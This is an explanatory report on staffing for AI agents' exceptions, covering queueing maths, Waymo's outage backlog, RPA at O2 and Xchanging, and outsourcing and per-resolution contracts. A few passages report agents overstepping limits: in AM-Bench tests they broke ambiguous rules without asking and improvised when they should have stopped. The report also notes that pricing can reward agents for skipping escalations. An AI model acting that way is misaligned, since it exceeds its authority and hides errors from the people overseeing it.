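The company should stop at 22%. If it went from 32% to 12%, it would save $2,500 an hour in staff time but pay $2,640 for extra errors. Under the earlier cost rule, the break-even error rate is about 24%.

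The agents' average error rate can hide this. At an escalation rate of 17%, the agents would be wrong on about 6% of all the cases they keep, well below 24%, but on 30% of the cases they most recently took over. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore audit the newly automated cases separately.

Staff also spend hours repairing some errors. *The Last Human Gate* includes these hours but counts them only once. If the $60 already covers repairs, or if the desk counts a returning customer as a new case, adding the repair hours separately would count them twice.

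The staff time saved is also worth $12.50 a case only if the company eventually employs fewer people or gives them other useful work. Dada and colleagues found in numerical examples that adding a chatbot may leave the number of staff unchanged, because the best policy can be to improve the service by having staff spend longer on each request before passing it to a more expensive expert.

### Why random arrivals need spare capacity

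The 80% occupancy in the formula is a rule of thumb. Queueing theory gives a better figure. It starts with the "offered load", the hours of work that arrive each hour. The desk receives 320 exceptions an hour, averaging 10 minutes each, so its offered load is 320 × 10 / 60, or 53.3 hours. If exceptions arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly 10 minutes, 54 people could handle them without delay. In practice, they arrive unevenly, and staff can't use quiet minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

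The table shows the resulting waiting times, calculated with the Erlang C formula, the standard model for call centres. The formula assumes that arrivals are random at a steady average rate, that handle times follow an exponential distribution, and that customers never give up.

| Seats | Occupancy | Exceptions that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 99% | 89% | 13 minutes |
| 57 | 94% | 52% | 85 seconds |
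| 61 | 87% | 22% | 17 seconds |
| 67 | 80% | 5% | 2 seconds |

The first three extra people cut the average wait by about 12 minutes, while the last six cut it by 15 seconds. A simple rule finds a reasonable point between these extremes. If R is the offered load, the desk needs about

R + β√R

seats, where β (beta) is larger the more the company wants to avoid delays. With β = 1, the refund desk needs 53.3 + √53.3 = 60.6, or 61 seats. Gans and colleagues trace the rule to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used such rules since 1913. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* tested it on systems from very small to extremely large, and its answer was either the best possible or within one staff member of it.

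The best β depends on how much customers' waiting costs. Under Gans and colleagues' formula, β = 1 is best when an hour of waiting costs about 1.3 times as much as an hour of staff time, or about $80 on the refund desk. If waiting cost ten times as much as staff time, β would be 1.68 and the desk would need 66 seats. The manager therefore needs only a rough estimate of the cost of waiting.

Real call centres strike very different balances between idle staff and waiting callers. At a catalogue retailer that Gans and colleagues describe, about 95 staff were busy only 65% of the time at the peak, and callers waited about a second. At a health insurer's 12 centres, staff were busy 91% of the time, about 40% of callers had to wait, and the average wait was 31 seconds. The retailer was taking orders, so a caller who gave up might have meant a lost sale.

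With 61 seats, staff have a combined 7.7 hours free in each hour, and the audits need only 1.7 of them. Nobody is waiting for an audit, so staff can do them when no exceptions are waiting, and the desk may not need separate seats for audits.

Exceptions may also need more spare capacity than ordinary cases because their handle times vary more. For small, busy teams, one approximation multiplies the average wait from the Erlang C model by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of handle times divided by their average. Erlang C assumes that c is 1. If a few hour-long disputes raise c to 1.5, the estimated wait is about 63% longer. Gans and colleagues warn that this approximation can be inaccurate for large teams.

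### One pool or ten teams

A company might split the 320 hourly exceptions among ten specialist teams, such as one for damaged goods and another for loyalty points. Each team would have an offered load of 5.33 hours and would need 5.33 + √5.33 = 7.6 seats, rounded up to 8. Ten teams would need 80 seats instead of 61, because one team can be idle while another has a queue.

By the same rule, the desk without agents would need 100 + √100 = 110 seats in a single pool. Agents therefore save 49 seats if staff stay in one pool, but only 30 if the company splits them into ten teams. By the Erlang C formula, about 22% of exceptions wait in either arrangement, but their average wait is 3.8 minutes in a small team and 1.3 minutes in the pool.

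Specialists may still be worthwhile if they work faster or make fewer errors. Bringing the total down to about 61 seats would require each team to manage with 6 people. Its average handle time would have to fall from 10 minutes to about 7, which is a lot to expect from specialisation alone. A company can get some of the benefits of both specialisation and pooling by letting specialists take other cases when their own queue is empty. Gans and colleagues describe a large call centre where staff were busy only about 80% of the time at the daily peak, and they suspect this was because specialists could not take ordinary calls.

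When staff handle every refund, most of the work is simple and anyone can do it. Once agents handle the simple refunds, the exceptions left for staff are more likely to need particular knowledge. This pushes a company towards small specialist teams just as its total number of staff falls.

### When every agent meets the same problem

The square-root rule works because customers' problems are mostly unrelated, so random highs and lows partly cancel out. But agents that share a model and a set of rules can all run into the same problem at once, which makes their exceptions peak together.

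Suppose the refund desk's payment service starts returning an unfamiliar message, and for an hour the agents escalate every case. The 680 easy cases add 46.5 hours of work to the usual 53.3. With 61 seats, the desk ends the hour with a backlog of 38.8 hours of work. Once the agents recover, staff can clear 7.7 hours of that work each hour, so the backlog lasts about five more hours. With 67 seats it would last 2.4 hours, and with 54 it would last nearly three days, even with staff working around the clock.

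*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the same bookkeeping in a simulation of software development. Escalations arrive in proportion to the work agents complete, and those that staff cannot resolve carry over to the next period. The escalation rate also rises as flaws build up in the code. Under these conditions, adding agents can create a permanent backlog. If the refund desk's volume rose by 20% and it kept 61 seats, its backlog would grow by 3 hours of work every hour.

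The best-documented surge came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs robotaxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

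The city's account describes more serious harm. According to a report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) on a public hearing in March 2026, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 instances. One vehicle delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo said the surge also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency services.

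Such a queue can grow quickly. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide. If 1,500 vehicles asked for help at once and each request took one minute, the last vehicle would wait roughly 21 minutes, even if all 70 people worked on San Francisco. It might then reach another dark traffic light a few streets later and have to ask again. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they took, so the real delays may have been quite different.

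The requests also depended on one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first. In that case, answering requests in the order they arrived would be slower than dealing with the whole junction at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the software in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are linked because the software's requests for confirmation created the work. Waymo says it adopted these checks out of caution in its early deployments and was adapting them to its current scale. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

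### Reserve staff, safe waiting or wider authority

An operation can prepare for surges by keeping more staff, by making it safe for cases to wait, or by letting agents decide more for themselves.

Reserve staff are the most expensive option. To avoid any backlog in the example above, the refund desk would need about 100 seats instead of 61. The extra 39 would cost $2,340 an hour, or $93,600 over a 40-hour week, and would use up most of what the agents save. Training people in other departments to help when needed is cheaper, but they have to practise, and a company-wide problem may keep them busy too.

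It is much easier to let a case wait safely where delay does little harm. Interiano wrote that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A refund agent can tell the customer that a person will decide by tomorrow and hold the payment until then. But waiting is safe only if the case doesn't get in anyone's way, and many of Waymo's vehicles blocked traffic lanes when they stopped. The equivalent problem on a refund desk is that customers who hear nothing write again, which makes the queue longer.

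Giving agents wider authority removes their need to send these requests. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its vehicles information about outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. At a refund desk, one person could similarly work out what the unfamiliar payment message means and apply that decision to all 680 cases, which is much faster than answering the same question 680 times. But if the decision is wrong, the agents will repeat the error in every case. If it raised their error rate from 3% to 10%, the extra errors would cost about $2,860 an hour, which is more than the reserve staff would cost.

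For refunds, it is probably best to hold the payments, have someone check a small sample of the cases, and then let the agents finish the rest under a rule that expires. A robotaxi fleet has less time, so it needs rules for foreseeable emergencies in advance and enough staff for the requests those rules do not cover. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study on supervising military aircraft described earlier, wants regulators to set rules for how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first but declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

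### How many workers can one expert support?

So far, everyone on the desk has had the same job. Many organisations have two levels, with workers who handle ordinary problems and experts who help with the rest. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed why this arrangement makes sense when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others to experts, so the company does not have to teach everyone to solve every problem.

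In the standard version of the model, the number of workers one expert can support is

1 / (helping time × share of problems passed up)

Helping time is the time an expert takes to answer one question, divided by the time a worker spends on one problem. Suppose workers at an insurer spend 30 minutes on each claim and pass 25% of claims to an expert, who needs 6 minutes to answer each question. Helping time is 6 / 30, or 0.2, so one expert can support 1 / (0.2 × 0.25) = 20 workers. If training cuts the share of claims passed to the expert from 25% to 10%, one expert can support 50 workers.

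Now suppose the insurer has 100 workers and 5 experts, and AI takes over the easiest 60% of claims without errors. The insurer needs only 40 workers for the remaining claims, which include all the difficult ones. These workers pass 62.5% of their claims to experts, up from 25%, so each expert can support only 8 workers and the insurer still needs 5 experts. Total staff fall from 105 to 45, or by 57%.

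### AI as the worker or the expert

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, extend this model to AI that makes mistakes. When AI does some of the workers' tasks, workers must check everything it produces and redo whatever is wrong. Using AI saves workers' time only if its error rate is below

(1 − checking time) / correction time

where both times are fractions of the time it takes to do the task by hand. If checking takes half as long as the task and correction takes 80% as long, the limit is 62.5%. This is a generous limit, but the saving is small even well below it. With a 3% error rate, checking and correcting still take 52% of the original time.

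Xu and colleagues conclude that a company using AI in this way should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can check the output and ask experts for help less often. The number of workers per expert first falls as AI replaces workers, then later rises as better workers need less help. The table applies the paper's formulas to a firm that starts with 100 workers. It uses one of the paper's sets of example values and assumes an error rate of 10%. Checking takes 40% of the time needed to do a task by hand, correcting takes 80%, and an expert's answer takes 50%.

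| Tasks that AI does first | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 79 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 58 | 10 | 5.8 |

The early fall in workers per expert is very small here, so a company would probably not notice it. Total staff fall by only 47% when AI does 80% of the tasks, because people check all of them. More knowledgeable workers also cost more. If the refund desk had to pay its remaining staff $70 an hour instead of $60, its cost per case would rise from $4.93 to $5.62, and the saving would shrink from 34% to 25%.

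AI can also take the expert's role and answer workers' questions, while experts check the work done with its answers. Xu and colleagues find that the company should then hire less knowledgeable workers, because help costs less. In another of the paper's numerical examples, with the same 10% error rate, a firm with 100 workers needs 28 experts before it adopts AI, 47 when AI can answer the easier half of all problems, and 30 when it can answer the easier 90%. The firm still benefits because its workers cost less, but a manager who expected AI advice to reduce the number of experts needed would have far too few.

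These results depend on strong assumptions. Experts in the main model can solve every problem, and checking catches every error. Real reviewers miss many errors, as the experiments described earlier show. The model also holds the firm's volume of work fixed and leaves out the price of the AI. The model's main lesson for staffing is that a company should decide what AI will do before it decides whom to hire.

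*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models the whole economy instead of one firm. Each person in the model has a level of knowledge, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. AI has a fixed level too, and firms can run as many copies as they can pay for. The effect on people depends on whether AI's level matches that of today's workers or today's experts.

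If AI is about as good as a worker, it moves people from routine work to solving exceptions. The best experts switch to helping AI, and the remaining human workers become less productive because the people helping them know less. If AI is about as good as an expert, some of the weaker experts move into routine work. In both cases the most knowledgeable people gain, and people whose knowledge equals the AI's lose. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

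Garicano's formula gives the number of copies one expert can support. In one of the paper's examples, AI solves 42.5% of problems and each request for help takes half as long as the work, so an expert can support 3.5 copies. If AI solves 85%, an expert can support 13.3.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower than with AI that can also do the work alone. A company that limits its agents to advising staff would protect some routine jobs but produce less.

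Nobody becomes unemployed in the main version of this model, but only because it assumes there is always more useful work than people and AI can do together. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people solve the problems the AI can't. The first version may suit an economy that keeps finding new things to produce. A refund desk is closer to the second, since it can't increase the number of refunds it has to handle.

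## What did software robots and outsourcing teach about exceptions?

Experience with software robots and outsourcing suggests that completing more than 90% of cases automatically can still save less than a third of the cost, and that suppliers who earn money from exceptions have little reason to prevent them.

Before AI agents, companies had two main ways to take routine office work off their own staff. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that follows written rules to repeat fixed steps in existing computer systems. Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another company to run a process such as customer service or invoice handling.

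### How a robot works through a queue

An RPA robot is a software program that logs in with its own user name and password, reads the screens a person would read, and types and clicks through a fixed procedure. Suppose a shop uses one to pay refunds that staff have approved. Each refund sits in a queue as an item with an order number, an amount and an account. The robot takes an item, enters the payment in the finance system, marks the item as successful and takes the next one. On software from UiPath, a large RPA vendor, items with a deadline come first, sorted by priority and then by deadline. The rest follow, sorted by priority and then by order of arrival.

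A robot can fail in two ways. In a business exception, the case itself breaks a rule. UiPath gives the example of a phone number with a missing digit, which the finance system won't accept. A system exception, which UiPath calls an application exception, is a technical fault, such as when the finance system freezes and the robot can't find the field it needs.

A retry may work once the finance system has recovered, but it won't supply the phone number's missing digit. UiPath's software therefore retries application exceptions if the company has turned this on, and by default does not retry business exceptions. ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* describes the same rule, with a limit on the number of attempts. The rule works only if the developer has labelled each failure correctly. If the finance system freezes just after paying $80, the robot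 also has to check whether the payment went through before it tries again, or it may pay twice.

If a software update moves a field to another screen, retrying will not help. Every item fails until a developer changes the robot, so a single cause can fill the exception queue within minutes.

Items that still fail go to a reviewer, who can see the data, the earlier attempts and colleagues' comments. A control room starts the robots, assigns them to queues and monitors them for problems. It is a software dashboard and, in large operations, also a team. UiPath's version estimates how many robots a queue needs to meet its deadlines and alerts staff when items are at risk of missing them. One organisation with more than a thousand robots staffed its control room day and night.

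### Telefónica O2

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a British mobile phone company that first tried RPA in 2010. By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. They covered 15 core processes, including SIM card replacements and credit checks, and about 35% of all back-office transactions. Blue Prism, which sold O2 the software, sponsored the research. Most of the figures come from Wayne Butterfield, the manager who ran the project, so they are best read as a successful customer's own account.

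O2 had moved much of its back office to an outsourcer in India. The outsourcer's staff on this work grew from the equivalent of 200 full-time employees in 2005 to 375 in 2009, and was about 250 in early 2015. Lacity and colleagues estimate that without robots, business growth would have raised the number to nearly 500. By that estimate, automating 35% of transactions reduced the offshore staff needed by about half. On the refund desk in the previous section, agents completed 68% of cases but reduced the seats needed by only 45%.

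A likely reason for the difference is that O2 chose processes by how much staff time automation would save, not by how easy the cases were. It automated a process only if this would save the work of at least three full-time employees. At 35 productive hours per employee per week, a four-minute task would have to occur about 1,575 times a week to meet that test. However, the estimate of nearly 500 is uncertain, and O2 had also been simplifying its processes.

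That simplification came before the robots and reduced headcount by 10%. In one process that O2 abolished, people checked that orders had been sent, although 99.99% of them had been. At one minute a check, finding one missing order would have taken about 167 hours, so automating the check would have wasted money.

The financial results are less certain than the volumes. The 2015 paper reports a return of 650% to 800% over three years, or 217% to 267% a year by simple division. A 2016 journal article by Lacity and Willcocks, also called *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2*, reports annual returns of up to 200%. SSON's *The ABC of RPA*, an advertisement for a talk by Butterfield, puts the first-year benefit at over £500,000. O2 also reported that calls from customers chasing a request fell by more than 80%, because the robots finished some requests in minutes instead of days. Faster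 routine work can therefore reduce the number of cases that reach staff elsewhere.

O2's robots did not recognise its best-known exception. When customers could first pre-order the iPhone, some excited customers ordered it several times. A person would probably have realised that they wanted only one phone, but the robot sent them several. No screen had changed and no data was missing, so nothing stopped the robot. O2 responded by adding what Butterfield called "common sense" rules, which its staff had never needed written down.

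UiPath's software now has an option that could catch this kind of mistake. A company can require every item in a queue to have a unique reference, so that a second order with the same customer and phone model would cause an error. But this would also stop an order from a parent who wanted two phones, so the company would miss fewer exceptions while giving people some needless ones to sort out.

### Xchanging

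Xchanging was an outsourcer that processed premiums and claims for the London insurance market. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) report in *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* that the company had 27 robots running 14 processes by June 2015. The paper prints the monthly volume of 120,000 cases with question marks, but InsuranceNewsNet's *London School of Economics Releases Second in Series of RPA Case Studies* gives the same number without them. Here too, Blue Prism sponsored the research and the results come from Xchanging's own managers.

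The robots completed 93% of cases, against an original target of 80%. Staff handled the other 7%, which were mostly business exceptions. System exceptions were rare and usually occurred when an application was down. At 120,000 cases a month, 7% is 8,400 cases. Assuming each person works 140 productive hours a month, handling those cases would take about six people at six minutes per case, or 15 people at 15 minutes per case.

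Despite the 93%, costs fell by only 11% to 30%, depending on the process. Blue Prism had told Xchanging that a robot could cost a third as much as an offshore employee. If robots had done 93% of the work at a third of the cost, costs would have fallen by 62%. Willcocks and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their description of one process suggests part of the reason.

In that process, insurance brokers send in details of premiums, and Xchanging creates a standard document from them. A robot that staff named Poppy created 25 of these documents in five minutes, compared with just over two hours by hand. But brokers sent the details in no fixed format, so a person first had to put them into a template that Poppy could read. The 93% therefore covers only the work done after a person had prepared the case, so it is not a straight-through processing rate. Exceptions that take longer than average,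 and the cost of maintaining the robots, could account for more of the gap.

Xchanging still needed two people to handle electronic insurance policies after simplifying and automating the work, because most of the remaining cases were business exceptions. The process had once needed 20 people, but falling demand had reduced that to seven before the automation.

Xchanging kept improving its robots after launch, since some problems appeared only in live use. It also set up every robot to run any process, which gave the company the same advantage as a single pool of staff. Managers told staff that they did not expect redundancies. They moved people to other work and hired fewer replacements for those who left.

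### Why few programmes grew large

O2 and Xchanging were unusual in running RPA on a large scale. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells automation services, surveyed companies about RPA every year. Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* reported that the share running it on a large scale had risen by one percentage point in a year, to 4%. Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte RPA report admits surprise at lack of vision and IT readiness* gives the years as 2017 and 2018, and the threshold for large scale as more than 50 robots. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2020), a survey of 441 executives, put the share at 13%. Another 23% had 11 to 50 automations and 37% had 10 or fewer.

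Some of the increase may come from a change in what Deloitte counted. The 2018 figure is for robots, while the 2020 report refers to automations, which can include other technologies. A robot is a licence to run the software, and several robots can work on one process. O2 had 160 robots and 15 core processes, so counting robots would have put it well into the top group, and counting processes in the middle one.

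The most common obstacle in Deloitte's surveys was fragmented processes, in which work passes between departments and systems that each handle it differently. Every variation needs its own rule or becomes an exception. In 2020, only 38% of organisations said they had mature definitions and standards for their processes. Among companies with more than 10 automations, 36% had not calculated how long the investment would take to pay for itself.

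Maintenance was often a heavier burden than companies had expected. According to IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users*, 69% of respondents in a 2022 survey had a robot break at least once a week, and 41% said a repair took more than five hours. The survey was for Robocorp, a vendor with an interest in showing that existing products were fragile. The weekly figure is also weak evidence of how reliable each robot is, because a company with 50 robots that each break once a year will have about one failure a week.

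At five hours each, 50 failures a year would take 250 hours to repair. But WorkFusion, another vendor, suggests one developer for every ten automated processes, so 50 processes would need five developers working a total of roughly 8,000 hours a year. Either robots break much more often than once a year, or developers spend most of their time on other upkeep, such as changing rules and testing. O2 had three developers for its 15 core processes, twice as many as WorkFusion's rule suggests, although those developers also built the robots.

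Expanding automation also becomes less profitable because a company automates its best candidates first. O2 had more than 60 core processes, made up of about 400 smaller ones, and Butterfield said many needed less than half of one person's time. Building and running a robot for each would have cost too much for the staff time it saved. Agents may be more useful for these small processes. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared UiPath's robots with an agent from Anthropic on data entry, monitoring and extracting information from documents. The robots were faster and more reliable on stable, repetitive work, but the agent was much quicker to set up and coped better with changing screens.

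### How outsourcers organise exceptions

Lacity and colleagues note that outsourcing and RPA both suit processes with high volumes, clear rules and little variation. Unlike software robots, outsourced workers can recognise an odd case without a rule for it, but the outsourcer still has to decide who may deal with it.

Outsourced operations usually handle exceptions in tiers. Front-line staff follow a written procedure, specialists take cases the procedure does not cover, and the client keeps some decisions for itself. Authority limits are tiered in a similar way. For example, front-line staff might approve refunds up to $100, supervisors up to $500, and the client anything larger.

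A front-line tier pays only if it solves enough of the cases it receives. Suppose an attempt by front-line staff costs $4 and a specialist costs $16. Sending every case straight to a specialist costs $16. If front-line staff try first and solve a share s, the average cost is $4 + (1 − s) × $16. This is cheaper when

s > 4 / 16 = 25%

Agents can push the share of requests that front-line staff solve below this limit. Suppose front-line staff could solve 80 of every 100 refund requests. If agents take over the easiest 68, front-line staff can solve only 12 of the remaining 32, or 37.5%. If agents take over 75, front-line staff can solve only 5 of the remaining 25, or 20%, and sending exceptions directly to specialists becomes cheaper. An outsourcer that supplies mainly front-line staff could therefore lose the whole contract before agents can do all of its work.

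Supervisors are a large part of the cost. *The Global Call Center Report* covers almost 2,500 call centres in 17 countries. Together they employ 475,000 people, an average of about 190 per centre. A centre of that size with one supervisor for every 15 staff would have about 13 supervisors.

That ratio depends on how often staff need approval. If 15 people each handle eight ordinary cases an hour and 10% of the cases exceed their limit, the supervisor has 12 approvals an hour, which take 24 minutes at two minutes each. If agents handle the ordinary cases, and each person instead completes 4.8 exceptions an hour with 30% over the limit, approvals take 43 minutes an hour. That leaves little time for training or quality checks, so the company would have to give staff higher limits or hire more supervisors.

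Outsourcers also check a sample of finished work, but the sample is often too small to judge an individual. A reviewer who checks five of a person's cases a month has an 86% chance of finding no errors if 3% of that person's cases are wrong, and a 73% chance if 6% are. Sampling works better for agents because many copies follow the same instructions, so their cases can be pooled. The 500 checks needed to review five cases from each of 100 employees would give a good estimate of one agent's error rate.

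Outsourcing contracts usually set service levels, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, with a penalty for missing them. In the queueing model from the previous section, with 320 exceptions an hour, 61 seats would answer about 83% within 20 seconds, while 57 seats would answer about 54%. The four extra seats cost $240 an hour at $60 each, or $9,600 over a 40-hour week. If the weekly penalty is less than that, the outsourcer saves money by missing the target.

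An overall service target can also hide delays in handling exceptions. If a contract requires the outsourcer to finish 95% of cases within a day and 5% of cases are exceptions, it can meet the target without finishing a single exception on time. The outsourcer may also have a reason to leave late cases until last, because finishing them no longer improves the figure. Exceptions therefore need their own service level and a limit on how long any case can wait.

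### Paying by the hour or by the case

O2 paid its outsourcer largely by the hour. The service levels covered speed and accuracy but did not reward a lower cost per transaction. Under such a contract, the client pays for every exception, and the outsourcer earns more when a case takes longer. Accuracy targets set a minimum quality for the work, but they give the outsourcer no reason to fix what causes the exceptions.

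When O2 decided to automate, it asked the outsourcer to build the robots and offered to share the savings. The outsourcer investigated for six months, then declined. Lacity and colleagues attribute the refusal to the outsourcer's business model, which relied on the difference between wages in India and Britain.

A rough calculation with invented prices shows why sharing the savings might have been unattractive. Suppose the outsourcer charges $12 an hour for each employee and keeps $3 as profit. Replacing 250 people who each work 140 hours a month removes $105,000 of its monthly profit. If robots cost a third of what the client paid for the staff, the saving is $280,000 a month. The outsourcer would need 37.5% of that saving to replace its lost profit, and it would also bear the risk that the robots did not work. Under any hourly contract, the outsourcer loses profit when robots replace its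 staff.

Charging per transaction gives the outsourcer a reason to work faster. If exceptions are priced higher, it also gives the outsourcer a reason to classify more transactions as exceptions. Suppose a client pays $2 for a normal refund and $10 for an exception, and sends 100,000 refunds a month. If 5% are exceptions, the bill is $240,000. If the outsourcer persuades the client to count any refund without an order number as an exception, and the share rises to 10%, the bill for the same refunds is $280,000. The client should define exceptions with examples before signing the contract, and audit how the outsourcer classifies transactions.

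An outsourcer paid a fixed price for every case, normal or not, has the best reason to prevent exceptions, because it keeps the money it saves. Xchanging considered a similar offer in 2015. It would take over a client's back office, automate it and underwrite the costs, and the client could take the work back after three or five years. However, a fixed price may also lead the outsourcer to save money by rushing or rejecting difficult cases.

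### Paying per resolved case

Some vendors now charge for an agent only when it resolves a case. Salesforce does so for one version of its agent, and Intercom introduced its customer service agent, Fin, in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. A company that uses one of these agents still has to employ staff to handle the exceptions, so its total cost per case is not fixed.

The definition of a resolution matters as much as the definition of a normal transaction. In the earlier example of 100 customer contacts, 72 conversations ended without a transfer, but the agent solved only 50 customers' problems. At $1 per resolution, the company pays $50 if only solved problems count. If every conversation without a transfer counts, it pays $72, or $1.44 for each problem solved. It might also pay twice if a customer returns with the same problem and the agent handles it again. A contract can prevent this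 by cancelling the charge when the customer comes back within, say, seven days.

Paying per resolution can also encourage missed escalations. Suppose the vendor earns $1 when its agent completes a case and nothing when the agent escalates it. If the vendor keeps the dollar even when the agent is wrong, the payment terms reward it for never escalating, though it may still want a reliable agent to keep the customer.

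A penalty can correct this. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, and suppose the vendor earns $1 for a correct resolution but forfeits it and pays a penalty of k dollars for a wrong one. It gains from letting the agent act only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × k

The refund desk wants its agent to escalate whenever p is below 90%. This requires a penalty of $9, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. In general, the penalty should be the fee multiplied by T / (1 − T), where T is the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 98%, the penalty would be $49 for each dollar of the fee.

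This assumes that the company finds every error. If audits find only 4% of them, as in the earlier example of a 5% sample, the penalty for each error found would have to be $249, which few vendors would accept. A more practical method is to estimate the total number of errors from a random audit and charge the vendor $9 for each, plus a refund of the fee. Both sides would then need to agree on how to draw the sample and who decides what counts as an error.

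Outsourcers such as Concentrix and Teleperformance now sell agents as well as staff. A client that buys both from one supplier has a single company to hold responsible, but the pricing can still encourage that company to route cases wrongly. If the supplier makes, say, 60 cents of profit when its agent resolves a case and $1 when its staff do, it has a reason to escalate needlessly. If it charges the same price for every case, it has a reason to keep exceptions with the agent even when staff should handle them. A single price combined with the audit penalty seems the best arrangement, because the supplier then pays for both needless and missed escalations.

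### Do agents fail more quietly than robots?

Software robots do not always stop when something unexpected happens. O2's robot, for example, kept going when it sent customers too many phones. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common claim that robots stop in such cases, whereas agents carry on and may do the wrong thing.

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, tested a robot and an agent on downloading breast scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. Each did the whole job twice, a week apart. The table shows the combined results.

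| | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports correctly downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | 3.0 cents | 18.7 cents |

The robot and the agent both made silent errors. The robot made five wrong downloads because of a fault in how it selected part of the page, and it did not detect them as failures. These errors stopped once the researchers found the fault in the logs and corrected it. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the website were the same. Schulz and colleagues could not say why. Intermittent errors are harder to find and fix, and they make a successful test weaker evidence that the agent will succeed next time.

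Success rates can also leave out such errors. In the paper, both systems have a 100% success rate, measured as the share of patients whose reports were all downloaded. The agent missed five reports in its first round, so its rate must have been calculated after the second.

The comparison favours the robot because the website did not change during the test. The agent also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already old by November 2026, so its error rate is weak evidence about the best current agents. The robot saves 15.7 cents per report but needs repair when the website changes. If a repair takes five hours and a developer costs $100 an hour, each repair costs $500, which is the saving on about 3,200 reports. If the website changes more than once every 3,200 reports, an agent that adapts without help would be cheaper, before counting the cost of its extra errors.

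Robots and agents therefore tend to miss different exceptions. A robot usually stops if it can't find a field, but it will process any case that fits its rules, however absurd. An agent can find a field that has moved and might well question a customer's third iPhone, but it can improvise when it should stop. In the AM-Bench tests described earlier, agents often broke ambiguously stated rules and rarely asked what the rules meant. Agents probably fail silently more often than robots, since they get past many of the obstacles that would stop a robot.

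A company can combine software robots and agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, a 2026 survey of how software uses language models, describes RPA platforms that now include agents as steps in a fixed process, such as summarising a message or sending it to the right person. People can inspect the results at set checkpoints, but nobody inspects what happens between them. Schulz and colleagues divided the work within their agent in a similar way. The model navigated the website, while ordinary code filtered and downloaded the reports. On a refund desk, an agent could read the customer's message and a robot could make the payment after a check of the amount and order number. Items that failed the check would go to the exception queue, where staff could see them.

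| | RPA | Outsourcing | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes exceptions | Data that breaks a rule, changed screens and failed applications | Cases outside the procedure or above an authority limit | Missing or conflicting information, low confidence, reserved decisions and requests for a person |
| Whether failure is visible | Usually, if the robot stops; not if a wrong case fits the rules | Partly, through questions from staff, quality samples and complaints | Often not, because the agent can complete the wrong action |
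| Who pays for exceptions | The company that uses the robot | The client under an hourly price; the outsourcer under a fixed price per case | Usually the company, even if the vendor charges only for resolved cases |
| How rules are updated | A developer changes the steps and tests them | The client changes the procedure and the outsourcer retrains its staff | The company changes the instructions, help articles or program code and tests the agent again |
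| What limits scale | Maintenance, and smaller savings from each further process | Hiring, training and supervision | Staff time for exceptions, and the difficulty of finding silent errors |

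## Has staffing fallen where agents do the routine work?

Some customer service departments have cut staff because of AI, but the average cut is small. In a summer 2026 survey, about a fifth of departments had made such cuts, and those departments had lost about a sixth of their staff. A few large companies reported much deeper cuts, but it is unclear how much of those cuts was due to agents.

### Gartner's surveys

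The main figures come from Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to the managers it surveys. It questioned 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and reported that 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers (Gartner, 2025).

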